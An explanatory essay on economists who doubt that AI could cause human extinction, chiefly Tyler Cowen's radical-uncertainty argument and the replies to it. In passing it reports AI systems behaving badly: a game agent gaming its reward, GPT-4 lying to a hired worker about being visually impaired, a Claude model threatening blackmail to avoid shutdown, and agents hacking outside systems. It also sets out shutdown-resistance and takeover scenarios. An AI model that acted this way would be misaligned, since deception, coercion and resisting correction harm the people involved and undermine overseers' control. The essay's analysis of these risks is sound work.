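# Economists who publicly doubted that AI could cause human extinction

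## The extinction argument and the economists who answered it

Since 2021 several well-known economists have publicly argued against the fear that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction. Some hold that nobody can justify such a forecast. Others think that dangerous AI is a long way off, that ordinary incentives would restrain it, or that the harm AI does today deserves the attention instead. The two most prominent are Tyler Cowen, a professor at George Mason University who co-writes the blog Marginal Revolution, and Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics. They were answering a case that mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists had built over half a century. Writers on the subject use the term "existential risk" for the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's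 prospects.

### The argument in four steps

Stripped down, the case for worry runs like this:

1. AI may come to exceed human ability in nearly every field.
2. The aims of such a system may differ from the aims of the people who built it.
3. A system with different aims would have both a reason to resist correction and the means to do it.
4. The result could be irreversible.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do, though authors define it differently. Acemoglu (2021), in *The AI we should fear is already here*, defined it as machines that reason and perform at human level or better in most activities, including those that require judgment, creativity and design. Cowen (2023), in *There is no turning back on AI*, defined it as AI that nobody can distinguish from human intelligence. A machine could meet Acemoglu's definition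 but not Cowen's, for instance if it worked far too fast to pass for a person.

Superintelligence is a stage beyond AGI, at which AI would be far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the extinction argument much of its present form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The route usually proposed from AGI to superintelligence is self-improvement. Once AI systems could do AI research, each generation would help build a better one, and progress would no longer depend on the pace of human researchers. The mathematician I. J. Good described this loop in 1965 and named it an "intelligence explosion". The transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence is now called takeoff. It would last days to months if sudden, or years to decades if gradual.

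The step about aims rests on the difficulty of alignment, the task of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers or users intend. Developers cannot simply write those aims down, so they reward the system in training for a measurable stand-in, and it may learn to score well in ways nobody wanted. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a commentary from a Washington think tank, collects several cases. In one, developers trained an agent to play a racing game by rewarding it for points, and it went round in circles collecting them instead of heading for the finish. In another, researchers asked OpenAI's model GPT-4 to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots, by hiring a person to solve it. The model told the worker that it was a human with impaired vision, a lie the researchers had not wanted but that got the task done.

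Bostrom's standard illustration of why a system would resist correction is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paper clips. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto and one of the doubters, has retold the story in economic terms, and Brookings follows his version. The AI first takes resources from every other activity, because more resources mean more paper clips. People then try to stop it. A stopped machine makes no paper clips, so the AI tries to prevent the shutdown for the same reason it gathered resources, and people are competing against something much smarter than they are. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal, because a system can reach it more easily if it keeps running and controls more of its surroundings. This is why the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio regards survival as the most dangerous subgoal a machine could form. A faint version of this resistance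 has already appeared in laboratory tests that the AI company Anthropic reported in 2025, in which a Claude model sometimes threatened to reveal an extramarital affair of the person about to shut it down.

Unlike most dangers that technology brings, this one is irreversible. When an aircraft crashes, investigators find the fault and the manufacturer changes the design. People can learn from the accident because they are still in charge afterwards. They would not get a second attempt with an AI system that could block its own correction.

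None of the four steps is certain. Let p₁ be the chance that AI comes to exceed human ability, p₂ the chance that its aims then differ from ours, p₃ the chance that it then successfully resists correction, and p₄ the chance that the outcome is then permanent and catastrophic. The risk through this route is p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄. For illustration, someone who gives every step even odds would put the risk at one in sixteen, or about 6 percent. If a critic persuaded that person to lower one factor from one half to one tenth, the risk would fall to 1.25 percent, which is still far more than anyone accepts from a bridge or a vaccine. To dispose of the worry, a critic must show that some factor is close to zero or deny that anyone has grounds to assign the probabilities at all.

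### Four kinds of doubt

The word "skepticism" covers at least four different claims about this argument, and the economists do not all make the same one.

Cowen denies that anyone can estimate the numbers. In 2023 he took a position of "radical agnosticism". He argued that nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would do and nobody can foresee what AGI will do, so every specific scenario, including extinction, is unlikely. He did not rule out the danger, and he supported work on alignment, some of which he had funded through his grant program, Emergent Ventures. Bryan Caplan, Cowen's colleague at George Mason, also distrusts forecasts of doom. He has bet money against Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer most closely associated with the prediction that AI will kill everyone.

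Other doubts concerned timing. Acemoglu wrote in 2021 that AI was far from general intelligence, and in June 2026 he told Fortune (2026) that really large gains in productivity would need something close to AGI. William Nordhaus of Yale, who won the 2018 Nobel prize for his work on the economics of climate change, worked out which signs would appear in economic data if growth were about to explode, and mostly did not find them. Claims about timing go out of date faster than the others. In July 2025 Brookings saw no evidence that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of an ordinary human technician, but by late 2026 AI systems were writing most of the leading laboratories' code and doing a growing share of their research.

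Gans and Robin Hanson accept more of the premises but give reasons the danger might be contained. Gans has argued that a superintelligence would hesitate to build a more capable successor, because it would have the same trouble controlling that successor as humans would have controlling it. Hanson, another George Mason economist, has debated Yudkowsky since 2008. He expects AI to advance gradually across many competing firms and systems, so that no single machine gets far enough ahead to overpower the rest. If either is right, advanced AI could have aims that differ from ours without causing human extinction.

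The claim that present harms should come first does not refute any of the four steps in the extinction argument. Acemoglu, its best-known advocate, calls AI one of the gravest threats humanity has ever faced in a passage quoted by MIT News, though not mainly because superintelligent machines might rule us. He worries more about jobs, surveillance and democracy. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who takes extinction risk seriously, promptly objected in *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* (2021) that it is nonsensical to conclude that AI cannot cause problems in the future because it causes problems now. That objection is sound, but present harms could still deserve priority if money and attention are scarce and the later danger is remote enough to wait. Brookings took roughly that view, conceding that alignment is unsolved and that general AI without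 it would be extremely risky, but holding that there was plenty of time.

So the case for putting present harms first weakens if AGI turns out to be near. Cowen's agnosticism does not, because he could see AGI arrive next year and still say that nobody knows what follows. But his view is hard to reconcile with the others' confidence, because if nobody can foresee the course of a radical technology, then nobody can foresee that AGI is decades away or that competition among machines will keep people safe.

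### Three economic ideas

Three ideas from the economist's ordinary toolkit recur in these disputes.

Equilibrium is a state in which no participant gains by changing behavior, given what the others do. In a busy supermarket, for example, shoppers move from long checkout lines to short ones until the lines are about equal and nobody has a reason to switch, all without a manager directing them. An economist who hears that one AI system will seize all resources tends to ask what everyone else is doing in the meantime. Rival firms, governments and other AI systems have their own interests, and their reactions may leave that system with nothing to gain from trying. But an equilibrium isn't necessarily a good outcome. An arms race can be one too, if each side would be worse off by stopping alone.

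Reasoning at the margin means judging a decision by the extra benefit and extra cost of doing a little more or a little less. A café owner deciding whether to stay open until nine compares the last hour's takings with the wages and electricity it uses. Applied to AI, this means asking whether the next million dollars, or the next law, would do more good against extinction or against some other harm, rather than whether extinction is a serious danger. Someone can think extinction is possible and still think the money or the law would do more good elsewhere. The method works best when steps are small and mistakes can be reversed, but the extinction argument is about a large step that could not be reversed.

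Economists also believe that prices reflect what investors know. If frost ruins the orange harvest in Brazil, traders who hear of it buy juice and drive up the price, so shoppers who have never heard of the frost pay more and drink less. By the same reasoning, if well-informed people expected AI to end the world, their trades should have some effect on market prices. In 2026 Cowen was challenging those who fear AI to make predictions that investors could act on. The journalist Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, replied that the investment advice he had received from such people was mostly to buy. They expect AI to become enormously powerful first, and for an investor that outweighs the chance of extinction.

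### What drew the economists in

Acemoglu published his newspaper article in July 2021, when the extinction argument still mostly concerned specialists and their readers online. On November 30, 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that let the general public try a capable AI system. Within weeks, Cowen discussed the fear of extinction in a talk at the University of St Andrews on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The blog post *Tyler Cowen on the existential risk of AI* (2023) reproduces his remarks, in which he wondered how a movement known for fighting malaria had come to worry about machines that turn people into paper clips.

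Two public statements then turned a philosophical argument into a policy question. In a March 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, asked laboratories to pause giant AI experiments and raised the prospect of nonhuman minds that might replace us. Cowen's essay appeared the same month. In May, hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. A pause would have helped some people and hurt others, and economists routinely weigh such effects.

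Official interest in existential risk then faded for a time. Brookings noted with approval that policymakers moved away from the subject at the Paris summit on AI in early 2025. Interest returned in 2026, driven by events at the AI companies. On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) shows the post with 24.1 million views within two days. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, complained that Coxon had not told anyone what to do about it.

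Later that month OpenAI released six reports of unexpected or concerning behavior in its models, according to ABC News' *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (2026). Four more incidents followed in October. Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reported that OpenAI rated two of them critical and had taken months to discover or disclose them.

Public opinion had also moved. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, found that 73 percent of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, added that they worried much more about people using AI to harm others, which is closer to Acemoglu's list of dangers than to Bostrom's. The change since the open letters has come from liberals. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to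 worry about AI ending humanity*, concern among liberals rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while among conservatives it went from 45 to 44 percent.

The economists returned to the subject after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked outside systems, but they disagreed with one another. In *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier*, Acemoglu (2026) attributed the hacks to bad training, whereas others saw them as signs that superintelligence was coming. Gans (2026) replied in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* that a machine can be both superintelligent and distorted, and that writers on AI safety had feared this combination all along. He was still optimistic that society could manage the faults after they appear, since it has learned to live with the faults of people.

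## Tyler Cowen's 2023 argument from radical uncertainty

Cowen's doubt is broader than the other economists' because it applies to every long-run forecast about AI, including optimistic ones. He set it out in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, published on Marginal Revolution on March 27, 2023, thirteen days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The Free Press, an online newspaper, reprinted the essay as *There is no turning back on AI* in the week that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google and warned against scaling AI up before anyone knew how to control it.

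Cowen had doubted the extinction story before GPT-4 came out, for a simpler reason. In an interview with Jon Baskin for the magazine The Point, partly reproduced in The Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen*, a post on a Stanford blog, he said he saw no evidence for the paper-clip scenario. He said the software could not act on the physical world in the way the story required, and it did not think, since it was only "a predictive language model." That kind of argument becomes outdated once AI systems can operate computers on their own, but the one he made in March did not depend on what AI systems could do.

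### The essay as a chain of premises

Cowen was writing a blog post rather than a proof, but the reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody foresaw what fire, the printing press or fossil fuels would bring in the long run.
2. AI is as radical a technology as those.
3. So nobody can foresee what AI will bring, and every specific long-run scenario is unlikely, human extinction included.
4. Destruction is easier to describe than survival, so people who argue about the future at length grow more pessimistic than they have reason to be.
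5. The stable world that Americans are used to is ending anyway.
6. So the real choice is whether to get something out of the upheaval, and we should go ahead with AI.

Cowen's main example is the printing press, which he credits with enabling the scientific and industrial revolutions. He weighs these benefits against the Wars of Religion and the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao. Nobody in Gutenberg's workshop could have predicted these benefits or harms, and Cowen would still take the press "in a heartbeat." But he thinks people forecast the short term tolerably well. In the interview with Baskin, he had himself predicted that AI would write about half of all computer code within two years or so.

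Cowen's fourth premise is that people who reason from a blank slate will, for psychological reasons, find the case for disaster easier to make the longer they spend on it. Anyone can describe the end of the world in a sentence, but nobody can explain what would become of wages, courts, schools and armies, and how it would all fit together, in a world where people live well alongside machines cleverer than they are. Cowen makes fun of the nine-part arguments that result, which rest on eight concepts from old discussions on LessWrong, the online forum whose members worked out much of the case for extinction.

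The stable world Cowen describes combines American dominance, which has kept Americans physically safe, with the absence of truly radical technological change. In 2023 he thought that AI was about to end the technological calm and that events in Ukraine and Taiwan might end American dominance. He uses this to answer an objection he raises himself, that no sensible person boards a plane without knowing whether it can land. He thinks nobody can avoid the uncertainty by choosing to keep the world as it is.

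Cowen calls AI a major, transformational advance and expects it to overturn most of our "apple carts." He concedes that the absolute amount of bad disruption will be high, but thinks the good will considerably outweigh it. He considers existential risk a real but distant possibility, and he wants people to keep working on alignment as they work on the safety of any other technology.

Cowen's argument about China comes late and takes up only a few lines. He argues that Americans lead in AI, so it may prolong American dominance a little, which he considers critically important. If Americans waited, they might get a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem instead. He rules out an international agreement because governments cannot even revive the World Trade Organization, make the United Nations work or stop the war in Ukraine.

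The day after the essay appeared, Daily Nous (2023), a news site for philosophers, presented it as a call for epistemic humility, meaning modesty about what anyone can know. That description fits the first three premises well, but not the conclusion that we should "take the plunge." Most of the dispute since has been about how Cowen gets from those premises to that conclusion.

### Knight, Hayek and Popper

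Cowen says very little about where the essay's central idea comes from. He tells readers that their "inner Hayekian (Popperian?)" should eventually pull them away from worries about extinction, but he never mentions Frank Knight, the Chicago economist whose distinction between risk and uncertainty underlies the phrase "radical uncertainty."

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), Knight used "risk" only for cases in which people can work out the odds. A champagne maker cannot tell which bottles will burst, but he knows from experience about how many will, so he treats the loss as an ordinary cost. The founder of a new kind of business has no similar cases from which to estimate the odds. Knight called this uncertainty, and economists now call it radical or Knightian uncertainty when nobody can specify the possible outcomes or their probabilities.

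AI seems to fit that description, but then it is odd that Cowen calls extinction "unlikely" in his third premise, because under Knightian uncertainty there is no probability to state. A strict follower of Knight would say only that nobody knows the chance of extinction. Knight also observed that business people facing uncertainty still form a judgment and act on it, which is close to what Cowen's critics asked him to do.

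Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among millions of people and that no planner could gather it in one place. In his 1974 Nobel lecture, he said that when an outcome depends on a great many particular facts, science can predict the general pattern but not the details. One of his examples was a ball game between players of about equal skill. To predict the winner, one would need to know the state of every player's attention, heart and muscles from moment to moment. But when a professional team plays a school team, anyone can predict the winner without predicting the individual plays, and people who fear superintelligence think a conflict between it and humans would be similarly uneven. Hayek's argument is therefore much stronger against a detailed story of how AI kills everyone than against the bare claim that the more capable side tends to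 win.

Karl Popper gave a shorter argument in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). The course of history depends heavily on what people come to know, and nobody can know today what people will only discover tomorrow, so nobody can predict the course of history. This supports Cowen's first three premises better than anything in Hayek does. But Popper accepted the conditional predictions that engineers make. He contrasted the forecast that a typhoon is coming with the statement that a shelter needs buttresses on a certain side to withstand one. Alignment researchers often make conditional predictions too, for example that a system trained to collect points will exploit flaws in the scoring, and Popper's argument does not apply to these.

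### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Scott Alexander replied within days in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, published on Astral Codex Ten. He defines the fallacy as reasoning that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. He thought people had made the same mistake for years about the arrival of AGI, moving from "nobody knows when" to "not soon." He could not tell what the strongest version of Cowen's argument was, so he tested three readings.

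On the first reading, the base rate of human extinction (how often it has happened in similar cases) is very low, and an uncertain argument shouldn't move us far from it. Alexander asks readers to imagine that astronomers spot an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. We would have no idea what it would do, but we wouldn't conclude that it was safe. There is no base rate for alien starships, and he thinks there is none for machines smarter than people either.

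A critic can always make up a base rate. There have been perhaps a hundred major inventions since agriculture, and none has wiped out humanity, which gives a rate of about 0 percent. Alexander answers with his own list: about a dozen times, starting with *Australopithecus*, a more intelligent species has succeeded a less intelligent one, and each time the predecessor disappeared, which gives a rate of about 100 percent. Paleontologists would dispute that list, since some of these species coexisted for long periods and others may have evolved into their successors. But he offers it only to show that the answer depends on the choice of comparison, and that Cowen had given no reason to prefer his own.

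Even a long list of inventions that didn't end humanity is less reassuring than it seems. If every major invention carried a 3 percent chance of ending humanity, we would still survive one hundred of them about one time in twenty. And anyone who checks how often humanity has died out will find that it never has, however high the risk was, because only survivors can check.

The second reading is that extinction is one possibility among many. On this reading, if there are a hundred possible futures, each has a 1 percent chance. In the starship example, the aliens may be scientists, missionaries or traders in need of uranium, or they may be long dead. One can keep adding possibilities, and each new one seems to make humanity safer. Alexander objects that the possibilities are neither equally specific nor equally likely. This reading seems to me the closest of the three to what Cowen wrote, since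 he says outright that all the possibilities are distant.

On the third reading, a scenario that nobody can prove has no chance of happening. Alexander recalls the start of the coronavirus pandemic, when doctors found no studies of whether the virus spread between people and announced that there was no evidence it did, though there was also no evidence that it didn't. Cowen does not argue this way in the essay, but his remark to Baskin about lacking evidence comes close. So does the objection, in a November column in Advisor Perspectives (2023), that no extensive body of peer-reviewed research supports the pessimists as it does warnings about climate change. That is a fair complaint about the quality of the case, but it does not justify putting the risk at zero.

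Alexander estimated a 33 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction, so he too thought that things would probably turn out well. But he wanted a number from Cowen. Cowen's phrase "distant possibility" could mean 33 percent, or the 5 to 10 percent that a survey had found to be the median answer among AI researchers, or 1 percent, and these call for very different policies. Alexander suspected that the phrase appealed to Cowen because it sounds like both an admission that the risk is real and advice not to worry.

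The survey figures have, if anything, risen since then. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), Alexander reports a larger survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, who questioned 1,580 AI researchers in 2024. More than half put the chance of human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 10 percent or more. Cowen could answer that AI researchers are no better than anyone else at foreseeing a technology's effects on the world, and he might be right. But the survey makes it hard to dismiss the worry as confined to one internet forum.

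### What an onlooker could have said about fire

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, answered Cowen paragraph by paragraph. He disagreed with Cowen about AI systems that surpass humans, but agreed with him about nearly every other technology. He thinks society blocks far too many houses, energy projects and medicines, and in 2023 he was content for people to use GPT-4.

Mowshowitz begins by disputing the history. He argues that someone who watched the first humans tame fire could have predicted that they would harness more and more of nature, multiply, dominate the Earth and destroy much of what other animals value. That prediction lacks detail, but it was correct and covered what mattered to the other animals. He points out that the Greeks told a similar story about Prometheus, whose gift of fire allowed humans to displace the gods. Mowshowitz's forecast about AI is equally general.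 If people create something that is more intelligent than they are, works faster, can copy itself and pursues goals, it will end up in control of the future unless something prevents it.

This reverses Cowen's third premise. Cowen treats extinction as the special case that needs many things to happen in a particular way, whereas Mowshowitz treats survival as the special case. He argues that most aims a powerful system might have are incompatible with human survival, so someone who is agnostic about those aims should expect extinction. But his argument also depends on how one counts possible aims. Developers train AI systems on human writing and reward them for behavior that people like, so a random draw from all possible aims is a poor model of how a system gets its aims. That training may still fail, as the boat in the racing game shows.

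Mowshowitz said he would stay off the plane that may not be able to land and work on air safety instead. He accepted that nobody was going to stop the model after GPT-4, but he rejected the inference that people may as well board this plane now because everyone will board some plane eventually.

### Dividing the same future in different ways

Under the principle of indifference, someone with no reason to favor any outcome should give them all the same probability. Both men run into a known problem with this rule, which is that the probabilities depend on how one lists the possible outcomes.

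| How the outcomes are listed | Outcomes listed | Outcomes with extinction | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity dies out; humanity survives | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Humanity dies out; it survives but loses control to AI; it survives in control | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| Humanity dies out; 99 different ways of surviving | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| Humanity dies out through disease, war, famine or a ruined climate; humanity survives | 5 | 4 | 80% |

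Cowen's statement that every specific scenario is unlikely is true of any sufficiently detailed list, but extinction is a category that includes every scenario with that ending. If someone tosses a coin ten times, each exact sequence of heads and tails has a 1 in 1,024 chance, yet the chance of getting at least four heads is 83 percent. Similarly, the chance of extinction across a thousand equally likely futures depends on how many of them end in extinction, and no one can work out that number from ignorance alone.

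The table also creates a problem for Alexander. He says that anyone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50 percent, and his example is the nonsense question of whether "bloxors" are "greeblic." Under that rule, each of the three outcomes in the second row gets 50 percent, which adds up to 150 percent. The rule works only for someone who has already decided that a question has two sides of equal standing. Alexander's argument that ignorance does not make extinction unlikely succeeds, but he has no better way of turning ignorance into a number. His own 33 percent comes from thinking about the question for a long time, and Cowen's fourth premise is that such thinking misleads.

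### Going ahead or pausing

Suppose that Cowen is right and nobody can foresee what AI will do. It does not follow that developers should go ahead, and it does not follow that they should stop. Some simple algebra shows what else he needs. Let p be the chance of extinction if AI development goes ahead at full speed, and q the chance if it pauses. Assume for illustration that a surviving world that went ahead is worth 10 percent more than a surviving world that paused, and that extinction is worth nothing. Going ahead is then the better choice if

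(1 − p) × 1.1 > 1 − q.

If a pause is perfectly safe, q is zero and going ahead makes sense only when p is below about 9 percent. If the pause has a 5 percent risk of its own, the limit rises to about 14 percent. If p and q are equal, going ahead wins however dangerous it is, because the danger is the same either way and only the benefits differ. (Someone who counts thousands of future generations would put the gain from having AI a few years sooner at far less than 10 percent, and the first two limits would drop accordingly.)

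We can't infer from radical uncertainty whether p is larger than q. Cowen gets his conclusion from the fifth premise, that the stable world is ending whatever anyone does, because this premise suggests that the two risks are similar. But it is hard to see how the loss of American dominance alone could make them similar. A war over Taiwan might kill millions of people without ending humanity. If a pause held AI back everywhere, the world would be more dangerous than Americans are used to, but it would not contain a superintelligence.

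Cowen's argument depends more on his few lines about China. If the United States pauses and China builds the same systems a little later, the pause avoids nothing, and q may be as high as p or higher. Mowshowitz allowed for this. He imagined, without endorsing the numbers, a 50 percent chance of death if America builds AGI quickly and 75 percent if China builds it. In that case he would go ahead "with heavy hearts," and he asked Cowen to admit to the 50 percent instead of treating an undefined risk as almost zero. But he was not convinced that China could make real progress on its own rather than by imitation, or that coordination was hopeless, and he thought that writers who declare it hopeless make the race faster and less safe.

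In the essay, Cowen applies his agnosticism to the pessimists' predictions but not to his own. He had said that nobody is good at predicting the medium-term future of a radical technology, but he makes such predictions about whether rival governments can agree on limits and how fast China would advance if America slowed down. His confidence that the good will considerably outweigh the bad is another. He could drop the agnosticism and defend these forecasts on their merits, or keep it and stop recommending the plunge.

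### What a defender of Cowen can answer

Alexander's summary is partly unfair, because Cowen never wrote that everything will be fine. He predicted panic and upheaval, and he recommended going ahead because he thought the alternatives were worse. His argument about stasis therefore deserves more attention than the fallacy that made the exchange famous. But Cowen also wrote that the risk should not impress anyone very much, and he supported that claim only by pointing to the unpredictability of the future and the bad habits of people who argue about it.

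The point about bad habits is stronger than the replies acknowledged. Ben Garfinkel, posting on the Effective Altruism Forum as bgarfinkel, observed that people who study existential risks worry most about the ones that are hardest to analyze. He thinks it can be reasonable to give such a risk a probability of something like 10 percent on first hearing of it. Anyone who does so should expect that, nine times out of ten, the full facts would show the danger to be unreal. Because risks drop off the list once people understand them, a high place on it is partly a sign of ignorance. Still, 10 percent is a high probability for extinction, and Garfinkel's observation is a reason to investigate sooner.

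Cowen says people's bias toward pessimism grows as they think because it is easier to destroy than to create. If that is true of the world as well as of stories about it, their growing pessimism is partly a recognition of fact. He also says most of us are psychologically unable to imagine living through real historical change, which would make us underrate catastrophe. He gives no reason to think either bias is stronger than the other.

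Noah Smith, an economist who blogs as Noahpinion, makes a more practical case. In *My thoughts on AI safety*, he notes that one can tell a story of unforeseen catastrophe about almost anything, including social media, video games and even universal literacy, which may have set humanity on a path to dwindling away. He argues that a species that let such stories stop it would never invent anything. But the stories are not equally good. Researchers have seen AI systems make weak attempts to prevent their own shutdown, and nobody has seen anything similar with literacy. Ignoring every such story is as crude a rule as obeying every one. The same objection applies to *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that would dismiss any long-range forecast held with low confidence, because people who discard a bad forecast still have to decide what to do without one.

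The strongest defense of Cowen applies the uncertainty to the remedies. A pause might give safety researchers time to catch up, but it might also let less careful developers take the lead, or prompt companies to stockpile computer chips and advance suddenly once it ends. If nobody can tell whether a pause raises or lowers the risk, even a well-founded fear of extinction is not enough to justify one. None of Alexander's three readings covers this argument, which doesn't assume that the risk is small. But it doesn't support taking the plunge either. It favors work that is useful on almost any view of the future, such as alignment research, which Cowen was already funding.

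Like Cowen, the mathematician Timothy Gowers professes ignorance about the risk and approves of safety research. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) explains that he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he did not know how worried he ought to be. With stakes this high, he wanted as many people as possible to think seriously about the question. If mathematicians lowered the probability of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, they would save more than eight million lives on average. Gowers took his ignorance as a reason to study the arguments, whereas Cowen had warned that the longer people study them, the more deceived they become.

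### Cowen's position from 2024 to 2026

In his later columns, Cowen wrote less about what nobody can know and more about what he expected to happen. This change began as early as May 2023, when the one-sentence statement on extinction came out. In *What the AI ‘extinction’ warning gets wrong*, he objected first to the word "extinction" and predicted that the statement would produce more backlash than agreement.

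A year later, in a column reprinted in the Irish Times as *To make artificial intelligence safer, use it more* (2024), Cowen wrote that people would remember May 2024 as the month the AI safety movement died and the real work of making AI safer began. In an extract posted on Marginal Revolution as *The death of the AI safety movement?* (2024), he dated the movement's peak to the March 2023 petition for a six-month pause. Since then, a Senate working group led by Chuck Schumer had backed federal support for AI research and stressed the need to keep the American lead. Cowen thought lawmakers had realized they would rather face the risks of American AI than Chinese AI with no American counterweight, and that China's conduct early in the Covid pandemic had made this clear to them. The biggest obstacle he saw was the hundreds of AI bills in state legislatures, including one in California that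 would have required prior approval for advanced systems.

Cowen returned to the printing press at the end of a later column, *The AI Safety Movement Is Dead*. In 2023 he had used it to argue that nobody can foresee what a technology will do, but now he used it to argue that such foresight is unnecessary. People solved very few safety problems before they built presses or computers, and they dealt with the rest case by case. He concluded that the way to make AI safe is to build it, let people use it and keep improving it. This is good advice for faults that people survive, such as dangerous books, but it assumes that AI will never produce a fault that they don't survive, which is the point in dispute.

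Cowen's forecast about the movement has held up badly. In the summer of 2026, immediately after receiving a Fields Medal, Jacob Tsimerman announced that he was giving up mathematical research for AI safety. He then founded the institute that Gowers advises. By October, as Alexander notes, the AI companies themselves were suggesting that developers coordinate to slow progress. Cowen was right that the pause proposed in 2023 would fail. But in 2024 he had counted the companies' behavior as evidence of the movement's decline, and he expected competition among them to spur further innovation.

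Cowen's writing in 2026 suggested that he expected AI to advance much further. In February, his column for The Free Press called the moment when AI systems start building their own code a historic breakthrough. In March he published a monograph on the decline of marginalism, the economics built on reasoning at the margin. *Tyler Cowen has thrown in the towel* (2026), a response on the blog New Savanna, describes a final chapter in which Cowen asks what will replace marginalism and laments that the old intuitions no longer seem to work. In another Free Press column, from around the start of August, he argued that AI had cleared many major hurdles and had a clear path to further progress, though he did not dismiss the possibility of a financial bubble.

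He expects the effects on society to come more slowly. New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) relays a summary of a keynote in which he argued that human bottlenecks would limit the gain in annual economic growth to about half a percentage point. According to the summary, he also expected jobs and social status to change radically without mass unemployment, and saw AI as "plan A" for avoiding a fiscal crisis. These predictions may be sensible, but they are medium-term predictions about a radical technology, and he wrote in 2023 that no one is good at making those. Meanwhile, he has asked those who fear extinction for more precision than he once thought possible. He has told them to produce a formal model, to buy put options, which pay out if prices fall, and, as Yglesias reported in September, to make predictions that investors can use.

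Cowen's argument about China has hardly changed in three years. In March 2026 he published a column in The Free Press titled "How to Lose the AI Arms Race." According to its subheading, government might be tempted to put the brakes on AI, but America's enemies would not. In 2023 this was a supporting point in an essay about the limits of foresight. It is a better argument than his agnosticism because evidence can count against it. It would fail if the United States and China agreed on limits and each could verify that the other was keeping them.

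## Cowen's demand for a formal model, and the models economists built

Seven weeks after writing that nobody can foresee what AI will do, Cowen asked the people who fear it for a forecast he could check. He made the request on the economist Russ Roberts's podcast, EconTalk, in an episode released on May 15, 2023. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk*, reproduces the main passages. Cowen said he had asked many well-informed people for an "actual mathematical model of this process of how the world is supposed to end." As far as he could tell, nobody had built one in twenty years of serious discussion. People who worry about COVID or climate change have many models, he said, and anyone can inspect their assumptions and test them against data. He complained that people who fear AI instead publish very long pieces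 online that stack up arguments and make everyone more anxious. He invited them to join "the discourse of science."

Economists routinely ask one another for formal models. A modeler has to write down each assumption in a form that others can change to see whether the conclusion still holds. In an essay, a word like "control" or "power" can change meaning without anyone noticing. If an essay claimed that a superintelligence would seize the world's resources, an economist would want to know why it would rather seize them than buy them, how much it would lose in a fight, and what would happen if there were ten such systems of similar strength. A modeler would have to make an assumption about each of these questions, which an essayist could leave open.

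Cowen also wanted outside review. In 2025 a group of forecasters published *AI 2027*, a scenario that drew on a numerical model of how soon AI would take over programming. An outside critic found serious faults in the model. Cowen recommended the critique and said the forecasters should have submitted their work to a journal. That seems fair, since referees might have caught the faults before publication.

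Cowen also had a political reason. According to the published description of the EconTalk episode *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he thought the worriers were too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state over a risk that is far from certain. On this view, someone who proposes a law should have to justify it more strongly than someone who is only making an argument.

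### How the worried replied

Some of them said that the models already existed. One reader of the forum post pointed to a 2022 report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who had divided the path to catastrophe before 2070 into six steps and given each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had happened. His figures were 65, 80, 40, 65, 40 and 95 percent, which multiply to about 5 percent. (He later raised his estimate to more than 10 percent.) The reader doubted that Cowen would like the report, and I. J. Good's successors had built little else that he would like. Other researchers had modeled when computers would become powerful enough for AGI, or how fast growth would then accelerate, but those models don't cover AI killing people. Carlsmith's report covers the whole path to catastrophe, but its probabilities are one careful person's judgments, which to an economist are closer to a survey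 answer than to a model.

Another reader built a model from scratch. In it, alignment improves at first and then collapses once AI systems become better at deceiving people than people are at overseeing them. The reader sent it to Cowen and reported that they agreed it was cool but not actual evidence. The model produces a collapse only if its builder assumes that deception will outrun oversight, and the algebra can't show whether that assumption is right. Any quick answer to Cowen's challenge has the same problem.

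A third reader rejected the demand altogether, writing that with so much radical uncertainty about where AI is going, any mathematics would be a "pretense of knowledge." That phrase is the title of Hayek's Nobel lecture, and Cowen had himself appealed to Hayek in March. The two demands Cowen made that spring do conflict. If nobody can predict the course of a radical technology, nobody can build the model he wanted, and the lack of one is not evidence about the danger either way.

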